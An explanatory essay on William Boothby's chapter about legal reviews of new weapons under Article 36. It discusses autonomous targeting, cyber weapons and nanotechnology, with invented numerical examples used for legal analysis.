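# William H. Boothby's "The Legal Challenges of New Technologies: An Overview" (2014)

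## What is Boothby's chapter, and what does a weapons review involve?

"The Legal Challenges of New Technologies: An Overview" is a chapter by William H. Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, on how states decide whether a new weapon is lawful. Boothby surveys autonomous weapons, cyber operations, nanotechnology and other military technologies, and considers what lawyers must do to judge whether each is lawful. The chapter is on pages 21 to 28 of Nasu and McLaughlin's *New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2014), a collection of fifteen chapters. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the international rules on how wars may be fought.

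The chapter is behind a paywall, so the open sources for Boothby's reasoning are a talk he gave in 2016 and published accounts of his books. The talk is the most concise of these and appears in *Weapons and international rule of law* (2022), the proceedings of a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. Boothby began by observing that international law already contains rules that determine whether a new weapon is lawful. He later asked whether people who want new bans would do better to get the existing rules properly applied. The chapter probably takes a similar view, but he also said that he had revised his thinking on what a "weapon" is, so the talk is not a reliable guide to the chapter's details.

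The book grew out of a September 2012 workshop at the Australian National University, where both editors taught law. In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, McLaughlin and Nasu start from the premise that nobody can judge how a technology affects the law without knowing the particular technology. Boothby's overview covers many technologies in eight pages. Copeland's *Legal Review of New Technology Weapons* (2014), in the same volume, discusses the difficulties states have in carrying out weapons reviews.

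Boothby spent thirty years as a legal officer in the Royal Air Force and retired in 2011 as deputy director of its legal branch. During that time he led the team of military lawyers that set up the United Kingdom's system for reviewing weapons. He wrote *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009; second edition 2016) and *The Law of Targeting* (2012), and he belonged to the group of experts that produced the *Tallinn Manual* (2013) on the law of cyber warfare.

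### The duty in Article 36

A weapons review is a state's own legal assessment of a new weapon. The duty to carry one out comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters did not define the key terms, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) traces much of the disagreement among states and scholars to that omission.

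Buchan interprets a weapon as an instrument for attacks, meaning acts of violence against the adversary. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that picks out suspected enemy fighters is a means of warfare, even where an officer makes the final decision to strike, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than the tactics soldiers use in a particular fight.

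The borders between these categories matter most to a state that reviews only some of them. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally, so its lawyers have to determine where a weapon system ends. In a workable example from the Netherlands and Switzerland, if a state installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, its lawyers must consider the sensor when they review the missile.

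Boothby's revised definition of a weapon, in the IIHL talk, covers any object, system or other capability that someone uses, intends or designs to cause injury or damage to an enemy in an armed conflict. This is broader than the ordinary idea of a weapon, and he wanted it wide enough to cover computer capabilities. Because it includes the word "uses", it also covers, on its face, improvised objects that nobody designed as weapons.

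An existing weapon can also count as "new". Buchan would require another review whenever a state materially changes a weapon it already has. Altering software that guards a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would be a material change, while making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He also argues that a state must review a weapon again when the state's own legal obligations change.

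Article 36 requires states to review a new weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The first review is due as soon as a state begins to study the weapon, even if it pays a company or university to do the research, but a light assessment is enough at that stage. Development requires a closer review. A state that buys a finished weapon must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on the conclusions of another government that already uses the weapon. The last review comes before the weapon enters service and can be brief if the earlier ones were thorough.

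The treaty does not specify who must do this work. Some states have standing committees, while others could leave it to one official. The reviewer, usually a military lawyer, needs enough technical understanding to interpret test results and the weapon's likely effects on the human body. The usual practical aid is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prepared after an expert meeting in January 2001, with comments from government experts of ten countries. The guide, written principally by Lawand (2006), advises states to combine legal, military, medical, technical and environmental expertise, but it is not binding.

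The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means that a reviewer can do more than approve or reject a weapon. If every use of the weapon would break the law, the state must not field it. If only some uses would, the reviewer can approve it with conditions, which go into the operating procedures or the rules of engagement (the orders on when soldiers may use force). Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer should approve for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

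A reviewer assesses a weapon's normal or expected use. Almost any weapon can be misused, so a test that counted every possible abuse would leave armies with very few. What counts as "normal" is still open to dispute. In the 2016 edition of his book on weapons, Boothby objected to the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law because it framed a rule on exploding bullets around their foreseeable use. He preferred to ask what a weapon usually does when soldiers use it for its designed purpose and in the intended way. Suppose a state buys an exploding round for use against vehicles. Soldiers will foreseeably fire some of those rounds at people, which counts against the round under the ICRC's test but much less under Boothby's. His test is easier to apply and spares a state from losing a useful weapon because of a few improper shots, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever defines the weapon's purpose.

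### States outside the treaty

As a treaty rule, Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja counted 174 parties at the time of writing and 22 states outside the protocol, including India, Israel, Turkey and Indonesia. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed it but not ratified it.

Boothby told the IIHL meeting that all states have a duty to review new weapons and that too few comply. The poor compliance is hard to dispute, but a duty on all states needs a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty and rests on what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. Buchan finds the case for such a rule awkward. In its favour, a review duty appeared in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and more than 170 states have since accepted Article 36. But fewer than twenty states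 are known to carry out reviews. Among states outside the treaty containing Article 36, only Israel and the United States are known to do so, and neither accepts that custom requires it. The American government describes its reviews as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews as the best way to keep its weapons lawful but does not mention an obligation.

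A general duty to review weapons may also follow from Article 1 of each of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. The ICRC takes the view that a state cannot do this without reviewing its new weapons. Buchan thinks this argument establishes only a duty to check a weapon against the law of armed conflict before fielding it, while Article 36 requires review from the study stage and covers all the international law that binds the state. If he is right, Boothby's claim holds for the final check but looks doubtful for the earlier ones. Either way, a state with no duty to review is still subject to the customary bans on certain weapons, though it has no obligation to check in advance whether a new weapon would break them.

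### The reviewer's questions

Weapons law is the part of the law of armed conflict that governs whether a weapon is lawful at all, regardless of the target. In the IIHL talk, Boothby set out its rules in order, and a reviewer can apply them as a series of questions.

The first concerns superfluous injury, also called unnecessary suffering. The reviewer considers whether the weapon is of a nature to cause injury that has no corresponding military purpose. A weapon that causes terrible wounds can still pass if the military benefit justifies them. The St Petersburg Declaration renounced small exploding projectiles because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so an explosion inside the body adds pain without any military benefit. Boothby's book also discusses a change in the English wording of the rule. An older text used "calculated to cause", which suggests that the designer's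 intention matters, while Additional Protocol I uses "of a nature to cause", which directs the reviewer to the weapon itself.

The next test is whether a weapon is indiscriminate. A weapon fails if it cannot be directed at a specific military target, as with a rocket that is only accurate enough to land somewhere in a city. Even a weapon that is easy to direct fails if nobody can reasonably confine its effects to the target, as with an infectious agent that soldiers carry home to their families.

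The third group of rules protects the natural environment. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons that are intended, or may be expected, to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to it. All three conditions must be met, so the threshold for prohibition is high. States outside the Protocol have a looser obligation to pay due regard to the environment as a civilian object. Boothby distinguishes both obligations from the UN Environmental Modification Convention of 1976, which deals with using the environment itself as a weapon, for instance by manipulating natural processes.

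Then the reviewer looks for specific rules on that type of weapon. Some rules ban the weapon, as with chemical and biological weapons, and others only restrict the circumstances of its use. The answer can vary between countries because a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Reviewers in two countries could reach opposite results on the same cluster bomb if only one of those countries has joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

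Some states add a fifth question, about how the law is likely to change. The United Kingdom's manual on the law of armed conflict provides for this. Buchan thinks the motive is almost certainly financial, since it makes little sense to spend years developing a weapon that a treaty may soon prohibit. He classes the question as policy, or perhaps national law, because Article 36 does not require it.

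Boothby presents the first four as existing law, and these are the binding criteria. His list does not include likely future law. He also insists that soft law, meaning expert manuals and other texts without binding force, cannot supply criteria for a review, although a manual may repeat rules that are binding for other reasons. This applies to the *Tallinn Manual*, which he helped to write.

Unlike Boothby, Buchan would have the reviewer look for specific bans first and turn to the general rules only if there are none. The order matters little, since a weapon that breaks any of the rules is unlawful to that extent. The two differ more over which rules a review should cover. Article 36 refers to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state, and Buchan takes this to include human rights law, so a reviewer of a mass surveillance system would have to consider the right to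 privacy. The wording supports his reading, which makes a review a much bigger job than the four headings suggest.

Some lawyers also treat the Martens Clause as a separate test that a weapon can fail. This old provision leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Buchan finds too little support for a separate test in state practice, and regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. Boothby's remarks on ethics in the IIHL talk suggest a similar view, since he described existing treaties as a record of how far states have been prepared to go in meeting humanitarian concerns.

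### Lawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Targeting law is a separate part of the law of armed conflict that governs whom and what a force may attack, and with what care. An ordinary infantry rifle passes every test above because a soldier can aim it at one person, and the wound it causes serves to take an enemy out of the fight. If the soldier aims it at a civilian, the shot breaches targeting law, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon. Conversely, an army that releases poison gas over an isolated enemy trench attacks a lawful target with an unlawful weapon.

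Indiscriminate weapons are easy to confuse with indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody could use it with the necessary discrimination, but an attack can be indiscriminate even with a very accurate weapon. Buchan borrows an example from the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein. A soldier who hears a rustle and fires blindly into a wood has probably made an indiscriminate attack. The attack is probably not indiscriminate if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood.

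Much of targeting law depends on circumstances in this way. The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and nobody can judge that without knowing the target and who is nearby. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, and these depend on the same information. The commander at the time has at least some of it, but a reviewer assessing the weapon years before it is fired has none.

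So the reviewer mostly leaves targeting law to the commander. But where a weapon would make that law harder to obey, Buchan wants the reviewer to attach conditions, such as a warning against using a mortar near civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to them. This relies on a person to read the warning and apply targeting law when using the weapon. In his IIHL talk, Boothby argued that a weapon that seeks its own targets and decides whether to attack them has to meet the requirements of targeting law at the review itself.

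## What must a reviewer ask about a weapon that selects its own targets?

Boothby brings targeting law into the review of a weapon that selects its own targets because people may be unable to apply that law once the weapon is in use. A reviewer who approves a rifle can assume that a soldier will look at each target before firing. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so no person makes that check. The reviewer has to ask how the force using the weapon could still do what the law requires of an attacker.

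Boothby set out the argument in *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, published in the International Review of the Red Cross issue *New technologies and warfare* (2012). He used "autonomy" to mean that software decides what to attack, so an aircraft that merely steers itself does not count. In *Autonomous Attack* (2015), he again thought that targeting law raised harder problems for these weapons than weapons law did. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), by the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt, gives one reason why weapons law is easier. The ban on superfluous injury concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, and autonomy only changes how the weapon comes to hit that person.

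### Who takes the precautions in attack?

Under the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacks that would break the proportionality rule. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, and must warn civilians where circumstances permit. The United Kingdom interprets "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones.

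A state could use that interpretation to argue that if no person is present when the weapon chooses its target, precautions that need a person are not feasible and the law does not require them. Boothby rejects this argument because the state could have attacked in some other way and taken the precautions. He seems right, since otherwise an army could avoid its duty to take precautions by choosing a weapon that cannot take them.

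Article 57 does not specify who must take the precautions it requires. Boothby cites the British military manual, which places the duty on anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staffs to a soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. With an autonomous weapon, most of that discretion belongs to the people who plan the mission, load the target descriptions and set the search area. The reviewer needs to know whether those people will have enough information, and enough control over the weapon, to take the precautions.

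The weapon may be able to do part of the verifying. In Boothby's example, software looks for the recognisable features of a tank, an artillery piece or an armoured personnel carrier. If it distinguishes these adequately from civilian objects, the attacker may satisfy the duty to verify, provided that the attacker also does everything else feasible. For example, according to Schmitt, if commanders can spare a surveillance drone that could first narrow down where the enemy forces are, they must not send the autonomous weapon in alone.

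Precautions that involve weighing one thing against another are harder to automate. Boothby's solution is for people to do the weighing before launch. Planners study pattern-of-life data, which show where civilians usually are and when they move. They use these data to estimate the civilian harm if the weapon attacks a given class of target in that area, during the planned search, with the munitions it carries. They already know what the software will recognise, so they can also estimate the military advantage. The British government, like some others, declared on joining the protocol that "military advantage" means the advantage from the attack as a whole. Boothby infers that the proportionality assessment should cover more than a single engagement. This supports his solution, because planners cannot foresee each engagement.

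This works best in deserts and remote areas of steppe or sea. It may also work in a less remote place if the data clearly show that civilians will stay away during the search. In a congested city, planners usually cannot predict the harm well enough, and Boothby concludes that launching the weapon there would breach Article 57.

The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet through advance planning. Pattern-of-life data describe what usually happens, but a column of refugees may cross a stretch of desert that was empty all month. A pilot who sees them can break off the attack, but nobody can call off a weapon that is out of contact. Boothby insists that all of Article 57 applies to autonomous attacks, but he explains only how planners could do the weighing in advance, and it is difficult to see how they could cancel an attack in advance. In a briefing on autonomous weapons, the Geneva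 Academy offers a partial answer by arguing that people should limit every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. The data are less likely to go out of date during a two-hour search of one valley than during a week-long patrol. A reviewer should therefore ask how long the weapon can search, how far it can travel, and whether anyone can recall it.

### A worked example

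The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a weapon's software detects 95% of the tanks it encounters and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The weapon searches two areas, each with ten tanks.

| Area | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
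| Remote plain | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

About two of every three vehicles that the weapon selects on the busy road are civilian, compared with about one in fifty on the plain. The software is equally accurate in both places, but on the road it has 99 times as many chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. A reviewer who sees only the test results cannot tell which outcome to expect.

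This is a good reason to approve the weapon only for stated conditions, and those conditions need to be specific. Suppose the reviewer wanted no more than one selection in ten to be civilian. The law sets no such figure, but with these error rates it would mean using the weapon only where there are at most about five civilian vehicles for every tank. Planners would then need a fair idea of how many tanks are in the area. If the intelligence is wrong and there are none, a weapon searching among 100 civilian vehicles will select about two of them. A condition as general as "avoid areas with many civilians" would not prevent that.

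Operators might also be able to make the software require stronger evidence before it selects a vehicle. It might then detect 80% of tanks and mistake 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On the busy road, it would select eight tanks and about one civilian vehicle, which is one or two fewer tanks and about nineteen fewer civilian vehicles than at the original setting. But if operators can change this setting in the field, the reviewer needs test results for every setting they may use, or has to restrict the settings.

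These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test range. The rates may change, because dust and bad weather degrade sensors and an enemy has good reason to disguise its tanks. The calculations also cannot establish whether an attack is proportionate, since a single civilian vehicle could be a bus full of people. But planners can base an estimate on them, which they cannot do with a general assurance that the software is 95% accurate.

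### Attacks on people

In 2012 Boothby confined his argument to military objects that a machine can recognise easily. He knew of no fielded system that could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and concluded that the law ruled out autonomous attacks on people for the time being. For that to change, the technology would have to make this distinction and also enable someone or something to make the judgements about proportionality and minimising harm. People are much harder to classify than tanks, since a fighter may dress like a civilian, and a surrendering soldier, whom the law protects, still looks like a soldier.

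In chapter 6 of *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* (2018), Boothby distinguishes highly automated weapons from autonomous ones. Markus Wagner quotes both definitions in his review of the chapter, *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace* (2019). Highly automated weapons "apply automation specifically to both target selection and engagement". Autonomous weapons apply programmed reasoning to determine whether something is a target and whether to attack it, including whether the attack would be lawful. Boothby thought that offensive autonomous weapons were unlikely, at that time, to be able to comply with targeting law.

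The tank-finding weapon of 2012 seems highly automated on these definitions, because it matches what it senses to a description and people do the weighing beforehand. It is still autonomous in the usual, wider sense, since no person acts after activation. The distinction is useful to a reviewer mainly because it determines whose judgement to examine. For a highly automated weapon, the reviewer asks whether planners can make all the necessary judgements before launch. If the machine is supposed to make some of them, the reviewer has to test how well it does so, which is much harder.

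### The case for new law

Boothby judges these weapons by existing law. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, calls for a ban instead. It sorts robotic weapons by the role people play. A robot with a human "in the loop" uses force only on a person's command. A person "on the loop" can override the robot, and a robot with the human "out of the loop" needs no human input. The proposed ban covers "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those in the last group and those with only nominal human oversight.

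Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, especially in modern conflicts, or assess a person's intentions. It also argued that no one could program a robot with the human judgement that proportionality requires. It saw compassion as a check on soldiers who might otherwise kill civilians, and warned that a dictator could order emotionless robots to attack the population without fearing that they would refuse.

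In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to halt the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots through national moratoria. He acknowledged that robots might avoid some human failings, such as killing out of panic or revenge, but said it might be wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill a person. If it is, even a target-recognition system that never made a mistake would be unacceptable.

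Schmitt wrote before Heyns reported and replied only to Human Rights Watch. His main objection is that the organisation confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. He argues that even a machine that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians can be lawful if there are places to use it where no civilians are at risk. He compares it with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War, which were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at military targets in cities but could be used lawfully against troops in open desert.

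This defeats the claim that every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, but it is less reassuring about the weapons that armies are likely to want in cities, as Schmitt accepts. He would treat an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for urban use as indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful as such, if it could not reliably identify combatants. A weapon that cannot distinguish lawful targets and is meant only for empty areas needs some means of keeping it there, such as a limited range or preprogrammed boundaries. Schmitt and Boothby would probably reach the same result in these cases, although Schmitt relies more on the rules on use and Boothby relies more on the review.

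Schmitt also thought a ban premature, because no fully autonomous weapon had yet got past the design stage and some might turn out to harm fewer civilians than existing weapons. A ban would give up that possible benefit, but states have accepted such a loss before. As Vincent Bernard noted in his editorial for the same issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, they outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield. States may also reasonably ban a weapon that has a few lawful uses if they expect armies to misuse it.

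Schmitt adds that if Human Rights Watch were right about the law, the weapons would be illegal even without a new treaty. That is true in principle, but each state would have to reach this conclusion for itself, and few are known to carry out weapons reviews. A treaty that merely repeated existing law could still influence states that had never considered the question.

### Human and machine judgement

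Part of the dispute is about how well people perform. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two of their own army's helicopters in northern Iraq and still mistook them for Iraqi ones. He also answers the point about compassion by citing Rwanda and the Balkans, where human emotions led to atrocities.

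These cases show that a person in the loop does not guarantee a correct decision. Showing that a machine would make fewer mistakes would require error rates for both people and machines under similar conditions. The *Vincennes* case supports giving crews clearer instruments at least as much as it supports replacing crews with machines.

On proportionality, Schmitt concedes more to his opponents than his tone suggests. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating likely civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast effect, the surrounding buildings and the probable number of people inside. He is confident that a machine could do the same. Assessing military advantage is harder, and he doubted that machines would do it robustly in the near future. He proposes instead that people set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target in advance, and adjust it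 as the military situation changes. Software could then refine the limit, for instance by raising it when it finds a concentration of tanks instead of a single one.

The limit on harm set by people resembles Boothby's advance planning and has the same weakness, because the value of a target changes. Schmitt himself notes that destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is near defeat. A limit set in the first week could permit far too much harm in the last, so a reviewer could reasonably require it to expire unless a commander renews it. Letting the software raise the limit goes further, because the machine then makes part of the proportionality judgement. The reviewer has to test its rule for doing so as carefully as its ability to recognise a tank.

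None of this answers Heyns's moral objection, but a weapons review is a poor place to settle it because a reviewer applies the law that binds the state. Even if it is wrong for any machine to decide to kill, a reviewer could not reject a weapon for that reason until states put the rule into a treaty.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Wagner agrees with Boothby that the review should start from existing weapons law. He calls Boothby's position centrist because Boothby neither assumes that technology will solve the legal problems nor rules that out. His main complaint is that the 2018 chapter covers responsibility too briefly.

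Boothby discussed legal responsibility for such weapons at some length in the 2012 article. A person who deliberately configures a weapon to attack civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though it can lead to disciplinary action and may oblige the state to pay compensation. If the weapon attacks civilians by mistake, Boothby would look at what its planners intended it to attack, so a mistaken strike on a civilian compound would not automatically be an unlawful attack on civilians. He also found it difficult to treat negligent manufacture as a violation of the law of armed conflict. The victims of an honest error might therefore have no claim under that law, although the same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions.

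The recogniser example narrows this gap a little. If planners know that the software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks and still send the weapon down the busy road, they should expect it to select about twenty civilian vehicles. They could hardly call the result a malfunction, because they failed to take precautions and the review's figures would be evidence of that.

Wagner fears what he calls "organized irresponsibility". One group writes the software, another decides to deploy the weapon and a third sets the mission parameters, and perhaps none of them understands how the whole system will behave. Technicians at the front almost certainly could not understand the code even with access to it. This is a fair worry, but planners can use a weapon responsibly without reading its code, just as a pilot can use a missile without reading its guidance software. They do need to know how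 often the weapon errs and under what conditions. The review is the obvious place to find out, but Wagner notes that reviews have long had a reputation for being ineffective. That is a serious problem for Boothby's approach, which relies heavily on them.

In 2012 Boothby thought it conceivable that humans might become so remote from the decision to attack that nobody could sensibly hold commanders and planners accountable. Attention might then shift to the software engineers. He did not think the technology had reached that point yet.

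The 2018 chapter also discusses driverless cars, where Boothby favours the California legislature's approach of examining what the technology can do and then deciding whether it is acceptable. He admits that this logic is "somewhat cold". Wagner wanted a closer look at the consequences of applying it to machines that kill people. Wagner points out that governments may find autonomous weapons hard to give up once they have them, and that the weapons could make it politically easier to start or continue a war. An Article 36 review has no obvious place for that last concern, because a weapon can pass every legal test and still make war more likely.

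## What must a reviewer ask about cyber weapons, nanotechnology and other technologies?

Before applying the legal tests to computer code, a reviewer has to decide whether the code is a weapon. That question does not arise for a machine that hunts for tanks, which is plainly a weapon. In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, Boothby (2013) offered a way to decide and then applied weapons law to several kinds of malicious software.

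### When is code a weapon?

Boothby decides whether something is a weapon by the injury or damage it does to the enemy. Poison gas is therefore a weapon even though it does not work by physical force. By the same test, he defines a cyber weapon as computer equipment designed, intended or used to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects. This includes code that burns out a computer's components or damages an oil refinery by interfering with its control system. Code for spying is not a cyber weapon, even if its operators could also use it to do damage.

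A reviewer therefore needs to know both what the code can do and what the force plans to do with it. If officers acquire a tool for spying and later decide to disable a pump with it, the tool becomes a weapon and needs a review, even though nobody thought one was necessary when it was acquired.

Loss of function is harder to classify. Boothby treats data as an "object" only when the target system cannot operate without it. If an attack on such data stops a waterworks from purifying water, he counts that as damage only if the plant needs repairs before it can restart. A temporary shutdown that merely annoys people is not damage. He does not define "repairs". Suppose engineers spend four days reinstalling the control software but replace no parts. This probably counts as repair, since the plant cannot run until they finish, but a state could insist that damage means broken hardware.

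The distinction also affects botnets, which are networks of computers that an attacker controls through malware. An attacker can use one to flood a target with messages until it can no longer serve its real users. The target normally recovers once the flood stops, so Boothby does not regard the botnet as a weapon. But if the target supports hospital patients who would foreseeably die without it, the same botnet is a weapon and needs a review.

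Requiring injury or damage keeps the number of reviews manageable, but it can produce odd results. Code that burned out one military router would be a weapon, but an operation that blocked a country's payment systems for a month would not involve a weapon unless it hurt someone or damaged something. Boothby's broader 2016 definition kept this requirement.

### Effects that spread through civilian networks

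Cyber operations usually work indirectly, and Boothby separates their effects into three orders. The first is the change to data in the target computer, the second is the effect on the service that computer provides, and the third is the harm to the people and systems that rely on the service. A reviewer has to consider all three, because harm to the service's customers may be the operation's whole purpose.

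Boothby tests a cyber weapon against the ban on indiscriminate weapons by asking whether its code can reach its target and reasonably limit its damage to that target. Only death, injury, damage and destruction count, so a botnet that slows down the civilian computers it has taken over is not indiscriminate merely because it inconveniences their owners. Malware that spreads damage uncontrollably is likely to fail this test.

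Boothby also mentions malware that attacks only the intended computer but is of a nature to harm civilians who use that computer's services, including users the attacker does not know about. He gives this as a possible example of an indiscriminate attack, which is easier to accept than treating it as a reason to ban the malware itself. Bombing a power station that serves both a barracks and a town also harms civilian customers, but lawyers would normally assess that harm under the proportionality rule, without calling the bomb an indiscriminate weapon.

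An invented example shows what evidence a reviewer would need. A state wants to stop an enemy factory that makes artillery shells. One team writes code that searches for the factory's controllers, the small computers that run its machines, and runs the presses too fast until they break. The code is meant to have no effect anywhere else. Another team proposes code that copies itself to every machine it can reach and destroys any control software it finds.

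Both programs are weapons, because they cause damage that somebody must repair. Neither is intended to injure anyone, so on Boothby's approach the rule on superfluous injury does not apply. The self-copying code fails the test for indiscriminate weapons, since nobody can keep it out of hospitals and waterworks once it is released. A reviewer might approve it for a military network with no outside connections, by the reasoning Schmitt applied to Scud missiles in the desert, but a soldier could still carry it out on a thumb drive.

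The factory code should pass if it can identify the factory. If it checks only the controller model, and the manufacturer has sold that model to 300 civilian plants, the code could break machinery in any of those it reaches. Checking for the factory's particular arrangement of machines would be much safer. The reviewer should ask for tests on a replica of the factory's system and on similar civilian systems, and should find out how the code gets in and whether anyone can switch it off.

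A third program might copy itself widely but attack only the factory's presses. This code could be lawful, because unwanted copies on civilian computers are not damage in themselves, but the reviewer would need much more evidence that the copies are harmless. If the code reaches 100,000 machines and one in 10,000 fails badly enough to need repair, about ten civilian machines will fail, and one of them may run hospital equipment. A test on 1,000 machines would find no failures about nine times out of ten.

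### Reviewing code before anyone has chosen a target

Rule 48 of the *Tallinn Manual*, on reviews of cyber weapons, has two parts. The first, as Boothby quotes it, requires all states to ensure that the means of cyber warfare they "acquire or use" comply with the law of armed conflict. The second applies the Article 36 duty to cyber means and methods. Boothby regards the first part as customary law and derives it from each state's general duty to obey weapons law. The manual is not binding, so his claim rests on that argument and on what states do. Even if he is right, "acquire or use" covers less than Article 36 does, and this narrower scope fits Buchan's view of the duty on states outside the treaty.

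Timing is a bigger practical problem, because a reviewer assessing a cyber tool during development may not know which computer the force will attack, what other systems depend on it or whether its users will pass the malware on. One such tool is a kill switch, hidden code that disables a computer on command or when its user does something routine, such as turning it on. An attacker can plant one by tricking someone into opening an infected file. Boothby concludes that, without knowing the target and how the malware might spread, the reviewer may be unable to say whether the tool is indiscriminate.

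Boothby would still have the reviewer examine every cyber weapon during development, work through its likely uses and identify any unlawful ones. The weapon's instructions should then specify when commanders need further legal advice. Additional Protocol I already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. For a cyber attack, the adviser would have to consider weapons law and targeting law together, using intelligence about the target's connections and customers.

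Boothby includes targeting law in the review of autonomous weapons because nobody may be able to apply it later. For generic cyber tools, he postpones part of the weapons law assessment until the attack, since it can't be done before then. This is reasonable, but a commander may not find out whether the weapon is lawful until the operation is nearly ready, and the adviser may have little time to check. The factory code avoids much of this difficulty because its developers know the target. The reviewer can therefore examine the actual circumstances, and Boothby says the reviewer must do so in such cases.

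Some treaties on particular weapons may also apply to code. Mines have to be "exploded", so code alone cannot be a mine. But Protocol II to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines a booby-trap as "any device or material" that kills or injures unexpectedly when someone does something apparently safe. A kill switch that cut the power to life-support equipment when an operator turned on a computer might qualify. Boothby leaves the question to each state, because some may decide that the device has to kill or injure directly.

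A reviewer should also consider what a cyber tool might bring under the state's control. If a state's hackers gain control of enemy chemical weapons, the state must not use them and must safeguard and destroy them as far as its control allows.

### Why nanotechnology has no treaty of its own

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials can behave differently at this size, for example by becoming stronger, more conductive or more toxic. Nasu (2012), in *Nanotechnology and challenges to international humanitarian law*, lists military uses including lighter armour, better sensors, more powerful explosives and very small aircraft. Most of these improve familiar equipment, so a reviewer can usually decide whether something is a weapon more easily than with code.

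No treaty deals specifically with military nanotechnology, and Nasu thought a preventive one unlikely. Arms control treaties usually come after a technology has appeared, and they define the banned weapon narrowly. Nanotechnology would be especially hard to define for this purpose, since a ban covering explosives, sensors and soldiers' clothing would make little sense. Governments also want the civilian benefits, such as better solar power and water filtration.

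Nasu and Faunce (2010), in *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry*, warned that no specific regulation comprehensively covered nano-weapons. Nasu (2015), in *Nanotechnology and the Future of the Law of Weaponry*, found "no legal gap or loophole" that a state could exploit to disguise a violation. These positions are compatible, because the general rules and existing bans apply to a weapon even if it has no treaty of its own. The later article is closer to Boothby's preference for applying existing law, though that law may not give a reviewer a usable answer.

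### Going through the existing bans

The German peace research foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control Approaches to Nanotechnology* points out that the annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention do not list gold, although very small gold particles could be used to cause harm. But as Nasu explains, the convention covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action on life processes, whether or not the annexes list it. The reviewer therefore has to find out how the particles cause harm. If they do so chemically, and the weapon relies on that effect, the convention bans the weapon.

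If the particles injure cells physically, the older ban on poison may still apply. *Nanoweapons* (2017), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision, reports an argument that this ban covers both particles that accumulate in the body and tiny robots that injure cells without biochemical action. This argument is plausible, but much less certain than the one under the chemical weapons treaty.

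The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Sweden proposed this broad wording in 1971 to cover synthetic toxins, and in 1986 the parties confirmed that the treaty covers artificially created agents. The American legal writer Robert Pinson argued that the treaty applied only to organisms and living products, which would exclude artificial ones. Nasu rejects his argument by citing this history, which is good evidence against it.

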